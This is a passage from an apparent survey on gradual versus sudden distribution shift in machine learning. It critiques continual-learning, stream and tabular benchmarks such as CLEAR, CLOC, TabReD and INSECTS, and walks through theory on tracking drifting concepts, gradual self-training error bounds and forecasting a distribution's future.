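*Continual learning* is the study of models that learn from a sequence of tasks or a stream of data, ideally without forgetting what they learned earlier. Many of its benchmarks use artificial sequences. Permuted MNIST consists of small pictures of handwritten digits, and each new task applies a new random rearrangement of the pixels to every picture. Split CIFAR divides a collection of labeled photographs into non-overlapping groups of classes, so a model might learn ten kinds of object, then ten others.

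In benchmarks built from a sequence of tasks, the data distribution stays fixed within each task and changes sharply at the boundary between tasks. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) note in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* that such sequences often involve little or no change for most of their length, which makes them better for measuring forgetting than adaptation.

Permuted MNIST is also a poor choice for comparing sudden shifts with the gradual ones in Wild-Time. Each rearrangement of the pixels is random, so the earlier ones give no information about the next. If a method could extrapolate on the yearbook portraits but not on permuted MNIST, the reason might be that the portraits change slowly or just that their changes follow a trend. A fair comparison would need sudden changes that are as regular as the gradual ones.

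Some later benchmarks blur the boundaries between tasks by mixing their examples, which produces something like mixture drift. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) instead keeps the images fixed and changes the label definitions. A revision may split a category, merge two categories, move the boundary between them or bring back an old definition. The researchers write the definitions, so they know exactly which images have a new correct answer after each revision. They could measure the size of a step by counting those images, which is impossible with ordinary dated photographs. But because the revisions are designed, they can't show how fast definitions change in practice.

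### Photographs in date order

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, object to artificial sequences partly because abrupt changes "may make the problem harder than need be", a claim close to Wild-Time's but more cautious. They instead use about 7.8 million internet photographs from 2004 to 2014, sorted by date and split into 11 equal buckets of roughly 700,000. Each bucket has 300 labeled photographs for each of 11 classes, including a background class, and the rest are unlabeled. CLEAR can therefore test both tracking and adaptation using unlabeled data.

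The buckets hold equal numbers of photographs, so they can cover different lengths of time. If people uploaded four times as many photographs per month in 2012 as in 2005, a bucket from 2005 would cover four times as many months as one from 2012. A fashion that changed at a steady pace would then seem to change four times as fast in the early buckets.

Using real dates doesn't guarantee gradual change either. EvoTrends, a dataset from *From Categories to Classifiers* (2023), has 21 yearly steps from 2000 to 2020, and its classes are the most popular products of each year. A class can be missing one year and present the next, so the set of classes changes suddenly even if the product became popular gradually.

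CLOC (Continual Localization), which Cai, Sener and Koltun released in 2021, is much larger. It contains 39 million photographs in the order in which they would arrive at the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the task is to predict which of about 700 places a photograph shows. The usual score is *online accuracy*. The model predicts the label of the next photograph, learns the right answer, updates itself and moves on. If f_i is the model after i photographs, its online accuracy after t steps is

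A_t = (1/t) · Σ_{i=1}^{t} 1[f_i(x_{i+1}) = y_{i+1}]

where 1[…] is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. This is tracking with extremely short steps.

Hammoud and colleagues showed that a predictor can do well on this score without using any photographs. Their "blind classifier" predicts the most common label among the last few examples. On CLOC, with the last ten labels, it was right 17% of the time, compared with 2% for their random baseline. On a collection of landmark photographs from Wikimedia Commons with 10,788 classes, repeating the previous label was right 50% of the time, compared with 0.01% for random guessing.

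This works because photographs of the same place arrive in bursts, for example when someone uploads all their pictures from a trip. Neural networks can exploit the bursts too. Hammoud and colleagues took a network that already had good general image features and kept retraining its last layer on only the newest photographs. It reached 82% online accuracy on the landmarks, far above the best existing method they tried. But it got only 5% right when they then tested it on images from the whole stream, because it had mostly learned which landmark was currently being uploaded.

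Their remedy is to leave a gap of S photographs between training and testing. A prediction then counts as correct if f_i(x_{i+1+S}) = y_{i+1+S}. They choose the smallest gap at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, which is 256 photographs for the landmarks and 16,384 for CLOC. With the gap, networks trained only on the newest landmark photographs lost about 70 points. Networks trained on a random sample of all past photographs scored about the same as before, which put them ahead.

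The bursts are real, and using them is sensible if the aim is to label the next upload. But they are unrelated to slow changes in how places look or where people travel, so high online accuracy isn't evidence that a method can track those changes. The gap of 16,384 photographs fixes this, and little long-term change can happen within it because it covers only 0.04% of the CLOC stream.

The bursts also make it harder to say whether the shift in CLOC is gradual, because the answer depends on how long each period is, as it does for the portraits. The mix of places may jump between batches of a hundred photographs but change smoothly between batches of a million.

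### Business records split by date

Much machine learning in industry uses tables of records, such as loan applications or deliveries. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets of this kind from earlier benchmarks. Leaving aside datasets with flaws, they found 53 that were collected over time and so might contain temporal shift. Only 15 of these had the timestamps needed to check.

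TabReD contains eight new datasets, half from public competitions and half from the systems of a large technology company. One task is to predict how long a courier will take to deliver groceries. Researchers train models on the oldest records, tune them on later ones and test them on the newest.

Rubachev and colleagues describe the shift in all eight TabReD datasets as gradual and contrast it with the more "extreme" shifts in other benchmarks. Their selection criteria require real tables, realistic data preparation, no leaked answers, and timestamps with enough examples to split by date. The criteria don't mention gradualness. They also don't require a loss of accuracy, which makes TabReD less biased towards harmful shifts than Wild-Time or WILDS.

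A single split by date cannot show that a shift is gradual, because telling a slow drift from a sudden jump requires scores for several successive periods.

TabReD shows that the way data is split affects which method looks best. Rubachev and colleagues made three splits by date and three random splits of the same sizes. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, had a smaller lead over simple neural networks on the splits by date. They suggest that XGBoost may benefit from random splits because these put records from the same period in both the training and the test data. TabR, a neural network that looks up similar training examples, also did better relative to the other methods on some random splits, possibly because old examples are less useful for new cases.

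Comparing results on random and dated test sets doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the random sets contain records from all periods and the dated sets contain only the newest. Some of the difference could come from newer records being harder or easier. Koh and colleagues designed their comparisons to avoid this problem. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) adds that the choice of tuning data matters more than usual under temporal shift, because developers have no data from the test period for deciding when to stop training.

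### Data streams, real and simulated

Research on data streams has a longer history of testing models on changing data, but it has few good real-world datasets. Souza and colleagues reviewed more than 150 papers in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) and found that the field relied on about 15 such datasets. Researchers often don't know when the data in these datasets changed, or whether the change was sudden or gradual.

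Several other benchmarks share CLOC's flaw that repeating the last answer scores well. In the most popular one, Electricity, the task is to predict whether the price of electricity in New South Wales will rise or fall. Repeating the last answer is right 85% of the time, compared with 81% for a standard classifier with drift detection. In the Poker-hand dataset, each hand is dealt from a full deck, so the hands are independent and nothing should drift. In the original order, repeating the last answer is right 43% of the time, as expected by chance. A widely used software package distributes the hands in a different order, for no stated reason, and repeating the last answer is then right 75% of the time.

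Souza and colleagues built a replacement, INSECTS, from recordings made by a trap that identifies flying insects. An insect crossing the trap's infrared beam produces a signal that depends on how fast it beats its wings, which varies with temperature. The researchers arranged the recordings by temperature to create streams with incremental drift, abrupt drift or a mixture of patterns. The signals and the cause of the drift are real, but the researchers chose the order of the recordings.

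Fully simulated streams give more control, because the experimenter sets the drift rate and knows the correct labels at every moment. In the *rotating hyperplane* generator, each example is a list of numbers *x*, and its label is 1 if the weighted sum *w*·*x* exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two numbers per example, the boundary between the classes is a line. The generator gradually moves this line, so points near it change label. Another common generator moves the centers of clusters of points. The disadvantage of both is that real change is usually more complicated.

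Sun and colleagues tried to keep more of the complexity of real data. They sort a dataset by one numerical feature, cut it into chunks and train a generative model on each chunk to produce as many similar examples as they need. For a sudden shift, they put examples from one chunk directly after examples from another. For mixture drift, they take the last n examples before the change and the first n after it and shuffle them together. For incremental drift, they sort these 2n examples by the chosen feature instead. The two gradual versions can therefore contain exactly the same examples in a different order, which helps separate the two forms of gradual shift.

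However, the incremental version may be less smooth than it looks. Suppose the feature is temperature and the chunks cover 10 to 20 degrees and 20 to 30 degrees. Before the transition, the examples come in random order and average 15 degrees. During the transition they are sorted, so they start near 10 and climb to 30. Afterward they come in random order again and average 25. The average rises by 10 degrees overall, but there is a drop of about 5 degrees at each end of the transition and a climb of 20 in between. A method could struggle with the two drops even if it handled the climb well.

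The most recent framework for testing drift detectors leaves incremental drift out. Drift detectors are programs that raise an alarm when a stream has changed. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, start with seven real datasets and shuffle each one to remove any change it already contains. They then choose a random starting point d_s and introduce one of four changes:

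- they drop some of the examples of one class;
- they relabel one class as another;
- they rearrange the features;
- they remove examples in which a certain feature is above its median.

In the abrupt version, the change applies to every example after d_s. The gradual version uses mixture drift, applying the change to an example at time t with probability (t − d_s)/w, which rises from 0 to 1 over a transition of length w. Both versions begin and end with the same distributions, so the total shift is the same size in both.

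Cerqueira and colleagues ran 14 detectors, with 50 trials for every dataset and type of change. Most had lower median scores when the change was gradual, even though the scoring accepted an alarm at any point in the transition or in the usual period afterwards. Gradual change was harder to detect but not necessarily more harmful, because most of these detectors monitor the model's errors, and errors that build up slowly give them less to detect.

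They call incremental drift relevant but do not consider it. Incremental drift needs a change whose strength can vary, such as a thermometer error that grows from 0 to 5 degrees. Most of their changes would be hard to adapt to this, since an example has either its old label or its new one, and there is no halfway point between two orders of the features. The omission matters because results for one form of gradual shift may not hold for the other, as Kumar and colleagues found with self-training.

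### A sudden shift of equal size

The table compares these designs. "Type of shift labeled" means that the benchmark records what changed or in which pattern.

| Benchmark | Natural timestamps | Drop required | Gradualness checked | Number of time steps | Type of shift labeled | Matched sudden condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild-Time | yes | yes | through accuracy, without a threshold | 4 to 84 | no | no |
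| WILDS | define the domains in 2 of 10 datasets | yes | no | 16 years for satellite images, none for most tasks | domain or subpopulation | no |
| Permuted MNIST, Split CIFAR | no | no | sudden by design | one per task | yes | no gradual version to match |
| CLEAR | yes | no | not a criterion | 11 | no | no |
| CLOC | yes | no | not a criterion | a stream of 39 million images | no | no |
| EvoTrends | yes | no | no, classes appear suddenly | 21 | new classes | no |
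| TabReD | yes | no | not a criterion | 3 (training, tuning, test) | no | no |
| INSECTS | replaced by order of temperature | no | set by design | a stream of recordings | yes | partly |
| Rotating hyperplane | no | no | set by design | any number | yes | possible |
| Sun and colleagues | no | no | set by design | any number | yes | possible |
| Cerqueira and colleagues | removed by shuffling | no | set by design | any number | yes | yes, for mixture drift |

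The benchmarks with natural dates rarely record what kind of shift they contain, and overall accuracy doesn't reveal it. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of class A and 60% of class B. If the share of A rises from 50% to 80%, accuracy rises from 75% to 84%, although the model recognizes each class as well as before. If the share of A falls, the model appears to decay. A slow change in the mix of classes could therefore produce the smooth decline that Wild-Time is designed to measure. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, recommend monitoring the success rate for each class separately, which stays level in this example. Their detector raised no extra false alarms when only the mix of classes changed, while detectors based on the overall error rate did.

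None of the natural benchmarks in the table pairs a gradual shift with a sudden one of equal size. The satellite images in WILDS are labeled by year and region, so one can compare a change of date with a change of place on the same task. But there is no reason to think that moving forward five years changes the images as much as moving from the Americas to Africa. INSECTS comes closer, because its abrupt and incremental streams draw on the same kind of recordings. But arranging the recordings by temperature does not guarantee that the sudden and gradual changes are equally large, so an experimenter would still have to match the starting and final temperatures and the number of recordings.

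Researchers could make a natural pair from the yearbook portraits by leaving out years. One version would show a model portraits from every year from 1930 to 1970, and the other would use the same total number of portraits but skip from the first year to the last. The endpoints would be identical, so any difference in accuracy on the 1970 portraits would come from the years in between. This would work for tracking and unlabeled adaptation but would be less useful for extrapolation, because portraits from only 1930 and 1970 show how far fashion moved, but not whether the change was speeding up, slowing down or reversing.

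## Theory of following a distribution that moves slowly

A developer who receives the correct labels for each year's portraits still has to decide how many old portraits to train on. A model trained on only the newest few has too little data, while one trained on forty years of portraits also learns fashions that have disappeared. Theorists have studied this choice since the early 1990s and have shown how much easier it is to track a distribution when it changes slowly.

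### How much of the past to keep

In the simplest setting, the model sees one new example at each step, predicts its label and then receives the correct label. At each step, some rule in a known class of models labels every example correctly, but this rule changes over time. The drift rate Δ is the probability that the rules at two consecutive steps disagree about a random example. The distribution of inputs stays fixed, so a change such as broader smiles in photos counts as drift only if it changes which label is correct.

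The other quantity that matters is the *VC dimension* d, which measures how flexible the class of models is. It is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose the class consists of cut-offs on hair length, and either side of the cut-off can be labelled as girls. These can label two portraits with different hair lengths in all four ways. With three portraits, no cut-off can give the one with the middle hair length a different label from the other two, so d is 2. A class with a higher d needs more examples.

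Suppose the developer trains on the last m examples. An example that is i steps old has an outdated label with probability at most iΔ, so about mΔ/2 of the labels in the window are outdated on average. Even if none were outdated, the model would still make some mistakes because it has seen only m examples, and this *sampling error* is about d/m. Together:

error ≈ mΔ/2 + d/m

A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest at m = √(2d/Δ), where the error is √(2dΔ). If the drift becomes four times slower, the best window doubles in length and the error halves.

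Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, proved a result of this kind, up to a logarithmic factor. Their method picks the model that disagrees with the fewest labels in the window. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, credit Long with later removing the logarithm, which gives a rate of √(dΔ). Helmbold and Long also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case for linear models and some other classes. For any method, some sequence of rules with drift rate Δ raises the error at a given step above roughly a seventh of √(dΔ).

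The formula for the best window depends on Δ, which a developer may not know. Hanneke and colleagues give a method that needs only the data. At the best window length, the expected number of outdated labels is m × mΔ/2, which equals d. Their method therefore extends the window into the past for as long as some model in the class makes only about d mistakes on it, up to logarithmic factors. This gives nearly the same guarantee as knowing Δ in advance, and it still works when the drift rate varies.

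Hanneke and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for linear models whose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. It needs labels for a fraction of about √(dΔ) of the examples, again up to logarithmic factors, so slower drift means fewer labels as well as fewer mistakes.

### The same change, spread out or all at once

These results compare a low drift rate with a high one, so the slower sequence also changes less in total. A fairer comparison, here with d = 10, fixes the total change at 1, meaning that the disagreements between consecutive rules add up to 1.

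If the change is spread evenly over 10,000 steps, Δ is 0.0001. The best window holds about 447 examples, of which about 10 have outdated labels. The bound gives an error near 0.045 at every step, or about 450 mistakes in all.

Now suppose the whole change happens in one step and the rule then stays fixed. A change of 1 reverses every label, so the older examples are useless and the best window starts at the jump. After k new examples the error is about 10/k, capped at 1, so the first ten predictions may all be wrong. But the error falls below 0.045 after about 220 steps and reaches 0.001 by the end, for a total of only about 80 mistakes.

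Ten jumps of 0.1 each, 1,000 steps apart, give a result in between:

| How a total change of 1 is spread over 10,000 steps | Highest error at any step | Mistakes in all |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 changes of 0.0001 | 0.045 | about 450 |
| 10 jumps of 0.1 | 0.11 | about 335 |
| 1 jump | 1 | about 80 |

After the single jump, the model has to learn the task from scratch once, and it makes about 80 mistakes whether or not there was an earlier rule. Under steady drift it never finishes learning, because old labels become outdated as fast as new ones come in. The gap widens with time, and over a million steps the same total change leads to about 4,500 mistakes if it is gradual and 125 if it is sudden.

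These figures come from upper bounds with constants and logarithms dropped, and the constants can be large. Helmbold and Long's condition, for example, requires the average share of outdated labels in the window to stay below a twenty-fourth of the error it guarantees. A real model may do much better than its bound in either case. The lower bound doesn't settle which total is larger either, because it applies to one chosen step, and the worst sequence for that step need not be bad at every other step. The calculation shows that slow change reduces the error at the worst step but need not reduce the total.

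The disadvantage of gradual change in this example also depends on labels being scarce. With unlimited labels at every step, the model would never be more than one step out of date. Gradual change would then cause 0.0001 mistakes at each of 10,000 steps, and the jump would cause one mistake at a single step. Both totals would be 1, a tie like the one in the earlier example of a fashion that moves 80 points. A few hundred yearbook portraits a year lie between the two extremes.

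Hanneke and colleagues also show that if the total change up to step T grows more slowly than T, some method's average error falls towards zero. For linear models in two dimensions, they prove that no method can guarantee this otherwise. The condition depends on the average change per step, whether that change is sudden or gradual. A rule that reverses completely at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on meets it, because the jumps become rarer, but a rule that drifts by 0.0001 at every step forever does not.

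Other theorists treat the two patterns as different problems. In *Learning changing concepts by exploiting the structure of change*, Bartlett, Ben-David and Kulkarni analyze rare but arbitrary changes separately from changes that are small on average. Keskin and Zeevi (2015) study a seller who sets prices while learning about demand. They find that the best revenue the seller can achieve, and the pricing policy that achieves it, differ sharply between "smooth" and "bursty" changes.

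### When no model is perfect

The √(dΔ) rate assumes that at each moment some model in the class labels everything correctly. This is unrealistic for small greyscale portraits, because even the best model will get some wrong. When no model in the class is perfect, theorists measure the *excess error*, which is how much worse the trained model does than the best one in its class.

Learning is slower in this setting. If a perfect model exists, a model with a 1% error rate gives itself away with its first mistake, which takes about 100 examples. If the best model is wrong 20% of the time, telling it apart from one that is wrong 21% of the time takes thousands. The sampling error is therefore about √(d/m) instead of d/m, and the sum to minimize is

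excess error ≈ mΔ/2 + √(d/m)

The best window length is (d/Δ²)^(1/3), and the excess error is proportional to (dΔ)^(1/3). Here Δ bounds the change in the whole distribution, including the inputs. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, credits Long with this rate and Barve and Long with the proof that it is the best possible.

With d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the best window is 1,000 examples and the excess error is about 0.15, more than three times the earlier figure. Over 10,000 steps, this adds up to about 1,500 extra mistakes, compared with about 620 after a single jump. Gradual change still causes more extra mistakes, but only about two and a half times as many, down from more than five times.

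Slowing the drift also helps less when no perfect model exists. The drift has to become eight times slower to halve the excess error, compared with four times slower when there is a perfect model.

*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives a method for this setting that doesn't require Δ as an input. The method starts with a window containing only the newest example and repeatedly doubles it. Before each doubling, it compares the r examples in the window with the newest 2r and stops if they differ by more than chance would explain.

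To make this comparison, the method reverses the labels of the newer half of the 2r examples and looks for a model that fits both halves. If the correct rule has not changed, no model can fit both well, because the halves now contradict each other. If a model does fit both, the older and newer labels must have followed different rules.

The guarantee for this method depends on the greatest distance between the present distribution and any other in the window, rather than directly on the drift rate. Mazzetto and Upfal give an example in which the labels in two small regions flip back and forth in turn. Every step changes the distribution by Δ, but no past distribution is more than Δ away from the present one. With a long enough history, their bound approaches Δ, or 0.0001 in the running example. A method that sets its window from the drift rate can guarantee only about Δ^(1/3), or 0.046.

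Two sequences with the same drift rate can differ greatly in how hard they are to track. If hair in portraits gets longer every year, old portraits gradually become less useful for training, but if it alternates between two slightly different lengths, they remain useful indefinitely. A benchmark that reports only the size of the yearly step would treat both cases as equally hard.

### Self-training, one period at a time

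Now suppose the labels stop in 1935 but the pictures keep coming. Kumar and colleagues analyze *gradual self-training*, which works as follows:

1. Train a model on the labeled portraits from the first period.
2. Use it to predict a label for every portrait in the next period. These predictions are called *pseudolabels*. Each is a definite "boy" or "girl", even if the model was unsure.
3. Train a new model on these portraits, treating the pseudolabels as correct.
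4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new model and the following period, until the last period.

*Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) still describes self-training as alternating between pseudolabeling and retraining. The alternative, *direct adaptation*, skips the intermediate periods and applies self-training only to the last one.

Kumar and colleagues construct an example in which direct adaptation fails completely after only two steps. Each input consists of two numbers. In terms of the portraits, we can call the first "clothing" and the second "hair":

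| Period | Girls (clothing, hair) | Boys (clothing, hair) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| 1 | (1, 1/3) | (−1, −1/3) |
| 2 | (1, −1/3) | (−1, 1/3) |

The original model uses only the hair value and predicts "girl" when it is positive. It is right about everyone in periods 0 and 1 and wrong about everyone in period 2. Direct adaptation therefore starts with pseudolabels that are all wrong, and retraining produces a model that fits them perfectly.

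Gradual self-training first adapts the model to period 1, where the pseudolabels are all correct. By then the hair values are close to zero, so clothing separates boys and girls by a much wider gap. Retraining makes the model rely more on clothing, and the new model classifies everyone in period 2 correctly.

This works only because the training rewards a wide gap and limits the size of the model's weights, a form of *regularization*. Without the limit, the model could triple its weight on hair, fit the period 1 pseudolabels with apparent confidence and then fail in period 2. More data would not help, because a model's predictions always match its own pseudolabels, so training on them need not change it. The same problem arises if the pseudolabels are probabilities instead of definite answers, because the old model already reproduces its own probabilities exactly.

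### How errors can multiply

Kumar and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models, which predict one of two labels from the sign of a score w·x + b. Because the weights w have length at most R, a portrait with a score of at least 1 on the correct side is at least 1/R from the boundary between the labels. This distance is the *margin*. The loss is 0 for such a portrait, 1 for a wrong prediction and somewhere in between for a correct prediction with a lower score.

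The size of a step is the Wasserstein-infinity distance, the farthest that any example has to move when the two distributions are matched as well as possible. Between distributions P and Q, this is

W∞(P, Q) = inf over f of sup over x of ‖f(x) − x‖

where f ranges over all ways of moving the examples in P so that they end up distributed like Q. Kumar and colleagues compute the distance separately for boys and girls and call the larger result ρ. If they pooled the two, the calculation could match last year's boys with this year's girls and miss the change entirely.

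The theorem requires ρR to be below 1, which means that no portrait moves as far as the margin in one step. The shares of boys and girls must also stay the same. If L_old is the loss of the old model in the old period, and the new period has n unlabeled examples, then with high probability

L_new ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) · L_old + α* + (a term proportional to 1/√n)

where α* is the lowest loss that any model in the class could achieve in the new period.

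The growth factor comes from counting wrong pseudolabels. The old model can mislabel a portrait after the shift only if its score on the correct side was at most ρR before. Each such portrait had a loss of at least 1 − ρR before the shift, so the fraction of wrong pseudolabels is at most L_old/(1 − ρR). The factor of 2 appears because wrong pseudolabels affect the bound in two ways. They raise the best model's measured loss during retraining, and the new model may also learn to repeat them.

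Repeating the argument over T steps gives a bound of (2/(1 − ρR))^(T+1) times the starting loss, if we ignore the 1/√n term. If the starting loss is 0.01 and ρR = 0.1, the factor 2/(1 − ρR) is about 2.2, and the bound is 0.24 after three steps and 0.54 after four. After five it exceeds 1, the highest possible loss, so it is uninformative. If some model fits every period perfectly, the bound becomes uninformative after six steps instead of five.

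The steps in this example are only a tenth of the margin. Making them even smaller would hardly help, because the factor never falls below 2. Cutting a given shift into more steps therefore doesn't by itself improve the guarantee. The next table shows what happens to a shift of 2.4 margins, assuming unlimited data and a perfect model in every period:

| Number of steps | Size of each step, in margins | Growth factor per step | Growth factor overall |
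|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 5 | 625 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 2.9 | about 4,400 |
| 24 | 0.1 | 2.2 | about 200 million |

The bound requires at least three steps here, because with fewer, some portraits could cross the whole margin in one step. Using more than four steps makes the bound worse. For long shifts in general, the bound is lowest when each step covers about 0.63 of the margin, not when the change is as slow as possible.

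Some of this growth comes from the method of proof. If the data do not change, the theorem still allows the loss to double at every step, but Kumar and colleagues prove separately that the loss can grow only in proportion to the number of steps. Repeated self-training can therefore do some harm even without a shift, because each model trains on the previous model's labels, including the wrong ones.

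When the distribution shifts, however, the error can grow exponentially. Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence in which the boundary is at 0, all negative examples are at −10 and most positive ones are at 1. At first, only a small share of the examples, α₀, are positives on the wrong side, at −0.1. A small group of positives then moves from 1 to 0.5, and in the next step to −0.1. The model labels them negative and retrains on these wrong labels, so the boundary stays where it is. Then another, larger group makes the same move.

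Each new group is twice as large as the last, until no positives are left to move. With α₀ = 0.01, all the positives are on the wrong side after 14 steps, and the model misclassifies half of all examples. No step is longer than 0.6 of the margin, and a boundary at −5 would have classified every example correctly at every step.

Kumar and colleagues also describe an ideal case in which errors don't accumulate. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud, unlabeled data are unlimited, and the first model is already close to the best one. If the clouds' centers move slowly enough relative to the distance between them, each update recovers the best model for the current period. They assume in the proof that each update finds the best model near the previous one, but they don't show that self-training does this.

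### Errors that add up instead

A bound that becomes empty after five steps is of little use for decades of portraits. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove one that grows much more slowly. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, explain the same result in more detail. If s is the average distance between consecutive periods and ε₀ is the starting loss, then after T steps the loss is at most

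ε₀ + O(T·s + T/√n + 1/√(nT))

up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of steps now roughly doubles the added loss, whereas in the earlier bound it roughly squares the growth factor.

The improvement comes from bounding each step differently. Wang and colleagues assume that the model's output and the loss both change smoothly as the input changes. When the examples move, the loss of any fixed model can then change by at most a constant times the distance. Retraining on pseudolabels adds some sampling error. Neither amount is multiplied by the model's existing error, so each step only adds to the error bound.

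Another difference is that the bound works with any Wasserstein-p distance, including Wasserstein-1. Wasserstein-1 is the average distance that examples move, while Wasserstein-infinity is the largest. A single portrait scanned upside down could make the Wasserstein-infinity distance huge but would barely change the average.

An additive bound can hold despite the example in which errors grow exponentially, because the bound measures each step by the average distance that data points move, not the largest. In that example, the largest distance is about the same at every step, but the number of points that move keeps doubling. The average distance per step therefore grows exponentially, and the error increases only in proportion to the sum of these averages.

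But the average distance also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of drift that affect self-training differently. Suppose every picture rotates by one-twentieth of the full angle at each of 20 steps (incremental drift), or one-twentieth of the pictures switch to the fully rotated version at each step (mixture drift). If we treat rotation as movement in a straight line, the average distance per step is the same in both cases, and so is the Wasserstein-1 version of the bound. Yet Kumar and colleagues found that gradual self-training worked well on incremental drift and gained nothing from mixture drift. Their theorem does distinguish between the two, because mixture drift makes the largest movement too big for the guarantee to apply.

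A more serious weakness of the additive bound is that it does not show that self-training helps. If we apply the same smoothness argument once, directly from the first period to the last, we find that a frozen model, one that is never updated, has a loss of at most ε₀ plus a constant times the distance between those two periods. This distance can't exceed T·s, the length of the whole path, and there is no sampling error from retraining. Apart from constants, the guarantee for the frozen model is therefore at least as good as the one for gradual self-training. Kumar and colleagues' bound grows faster, but it covers cases in which the frozen model gets everything wrong.

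### The best number of steps

Wang and colleagues use their bound to argue that there is a best number of intermediate periods. Adding periods gives the method more data, about nT examples in total, but also requires more rounds of pseudolabeling, each of which adds error. In their experiments, the error in the last period fell and then rose as they added intermediate periods.

The formula supports the idea of a best number less clearly than this suggests. Wang and colleagues calculate that, for a given maximum average step s_max, the bound is lowest at about

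T = (1 / (1 + s_max·√n))^(2/3)

This is never more than 1 if we ignore logarithmic factors. However, one step may not be enough to cover the distance D between the first and last periods, because T steps of average length s_max can cover at most T·s_max. The best possible number is then D/s_max, the smallest number of steps that can cover the distance.

The logarithmic factors could change this, but only by making the bound useless. For a three-layer network with ten steps and 1,000 examples in each, the logarithmic term in the full formula is about 24 if we take its constant to be 1. That would favor more steps, but a bound of 24 on the loss is uninformative when the loss can't exceed 1. So the theorem doesn't really explain why a moderate number of steps worked best in the experiments.

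The emphasis on path length is more useful. The total T·s is smallest when the periods lie along the most direct route between the first and last distributions, called a *Wasserstein geodesic*. *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) derives a bound with the same path-length term for networks that work on graphs, which are sets of linked items. When real data are scarce, He and colleagues use the geodesic to create artificial intermediate data. They match examples from two periods and generate new ones along the straight line between each pair. This requires features whose relation to the label stays the same in every period.

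Change over time seldom follows the most direct path, as the smiles in the yearbooks show, and the additive bound increases with every detour, however slow. If a fashion has returned to where it started and nothing else has changed, the bound is lower for a method that skips the years in between.

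## Theory of predicting a shift before it happens

Read literally, Yao and colleagues' sentence is about extrapolation. With no new data to correct a model, the size of the yearly shift matters less than whether the shift follows a rule that one can infer from past data.

### Three thresholds

Suppose hair length runs evenly from 0 to 1 across the portraits, and every student above some threshold is a girl. Misplacing the threshold by 0.01 then mislabels 1% of portraits. The threshold is 0.45 this year, and it could be changing in any of these ways:

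- (a) It rises by 0.01 every year.
- (b) It moves up or down by 0.01 every year, at random.
- (c) It switches between 0.45 and 0.55 every ten years.

Over a long period, all three move by an average of 0.01 a year. The table compares a model frozen at this year's threshold with the best forecast that someone who knows the pattern could make.

| Threshold | Error of the frozen model after 20 years | Error of the best forecast after 20 years |
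|---|---|---|
| (a) steady rise | 0.20 | 0 |
| (b) random steps | about 0.045 | about 0.045 |
| (c) regular jumps | 0 (but 0.10 after ten years) | 0 |

In (b), the best forecast is always the last value, and its typical (root-mean-square) error after h years is 0.01 × √h. Extrapolating a trend increases the error. For example, a forecaster who assumes that the next twenty years will repeat the net movement of the last twenty has a typical error of 0.063 instead of 0.045. In (c), the frozen model is right after twenty years only because twenty years is a full cycle.

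The yearly steps in (a) and (b) are equally small, but only (a) can be forecast exactly. The jumps in (c) are ten times as large, yet anyone who knows the period can forecast them exactly. So small steps are neither sufficient nor necessary for prediction. The frozen model also does much better on (b) than on (a), although nobody can predict (b). High accuracy on a slow shift is therefore weak evidence that a model extrapolates.

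### Learning the rule of change

An early formal treatment of this problem is by Lampert (2014), in *Predicting the Future Behavior of a Time-Varying Probability Distribution*. The method represents the examples from each period by a single vector μ_t, the average of their features. With suitable features, this average determines the whole distribution. The method then assumes that one fixed linear rule A turns each period's vector into the next, apart from a random disturbance:

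μ_{t+1} = A·μ_t + ε_t

It estimates A from the past and applies it once more to the newest vector. Examples in different periods need not be related, so the method suits yearbooks, where the students are different every year.

Lampert bounds the error in the predicted average of any sufficiently smooth function of the data. If μ̂_T is the vector computed from the newest sample and Ã is the estimated rule, the error is at most

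‖A‖·‖μ_T − μ̂_T‖ + ‖A − Ã‖ + ‖ε_T‖

The first term comes from the limited sample, the second from learning the rule imperfectly, and the third from change that the rule doesn't cover. Lampert designed the method for distributions that evolve smoothly, but no term measures the size of the step from one distribution to the next. Step size matters only if the rule is "no change", as it is for a frozen model, because the disturbance ε_T is then the whole step.

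Lampert tested the method on simulated data. In one simulation of mixture drift, the share of one bell curve grew from 20% to 80% in equal steps. With unlimited data, the predicted distribution matched the true one exactly, whereas reusing the last distribution left a distance of 0.07. When a single bell curve slid sideways (incremental drift), prediction reduced the distance from 0.27 to 0.09. Mixture drift, where intermediate data did not help Kumar and colleagues' self-training, was therefore the easier of the two to extrapolate in these simulations. With only ten examples per period, prediction under incremental drift was no better than reusing the last sample (0.31 against 0.28). The method also needs equally spaced periods and predicts only one period ahead.

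Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Domain Generalization*, allow the rule to be nonlinear. A map g turns each period's distribution into a prediction of the next. The best map, g*, is the one whose largest error over all periods is smallest, with error measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. If d_i is the error of g* in predicting period i, the sequence is *λ-consistent* when

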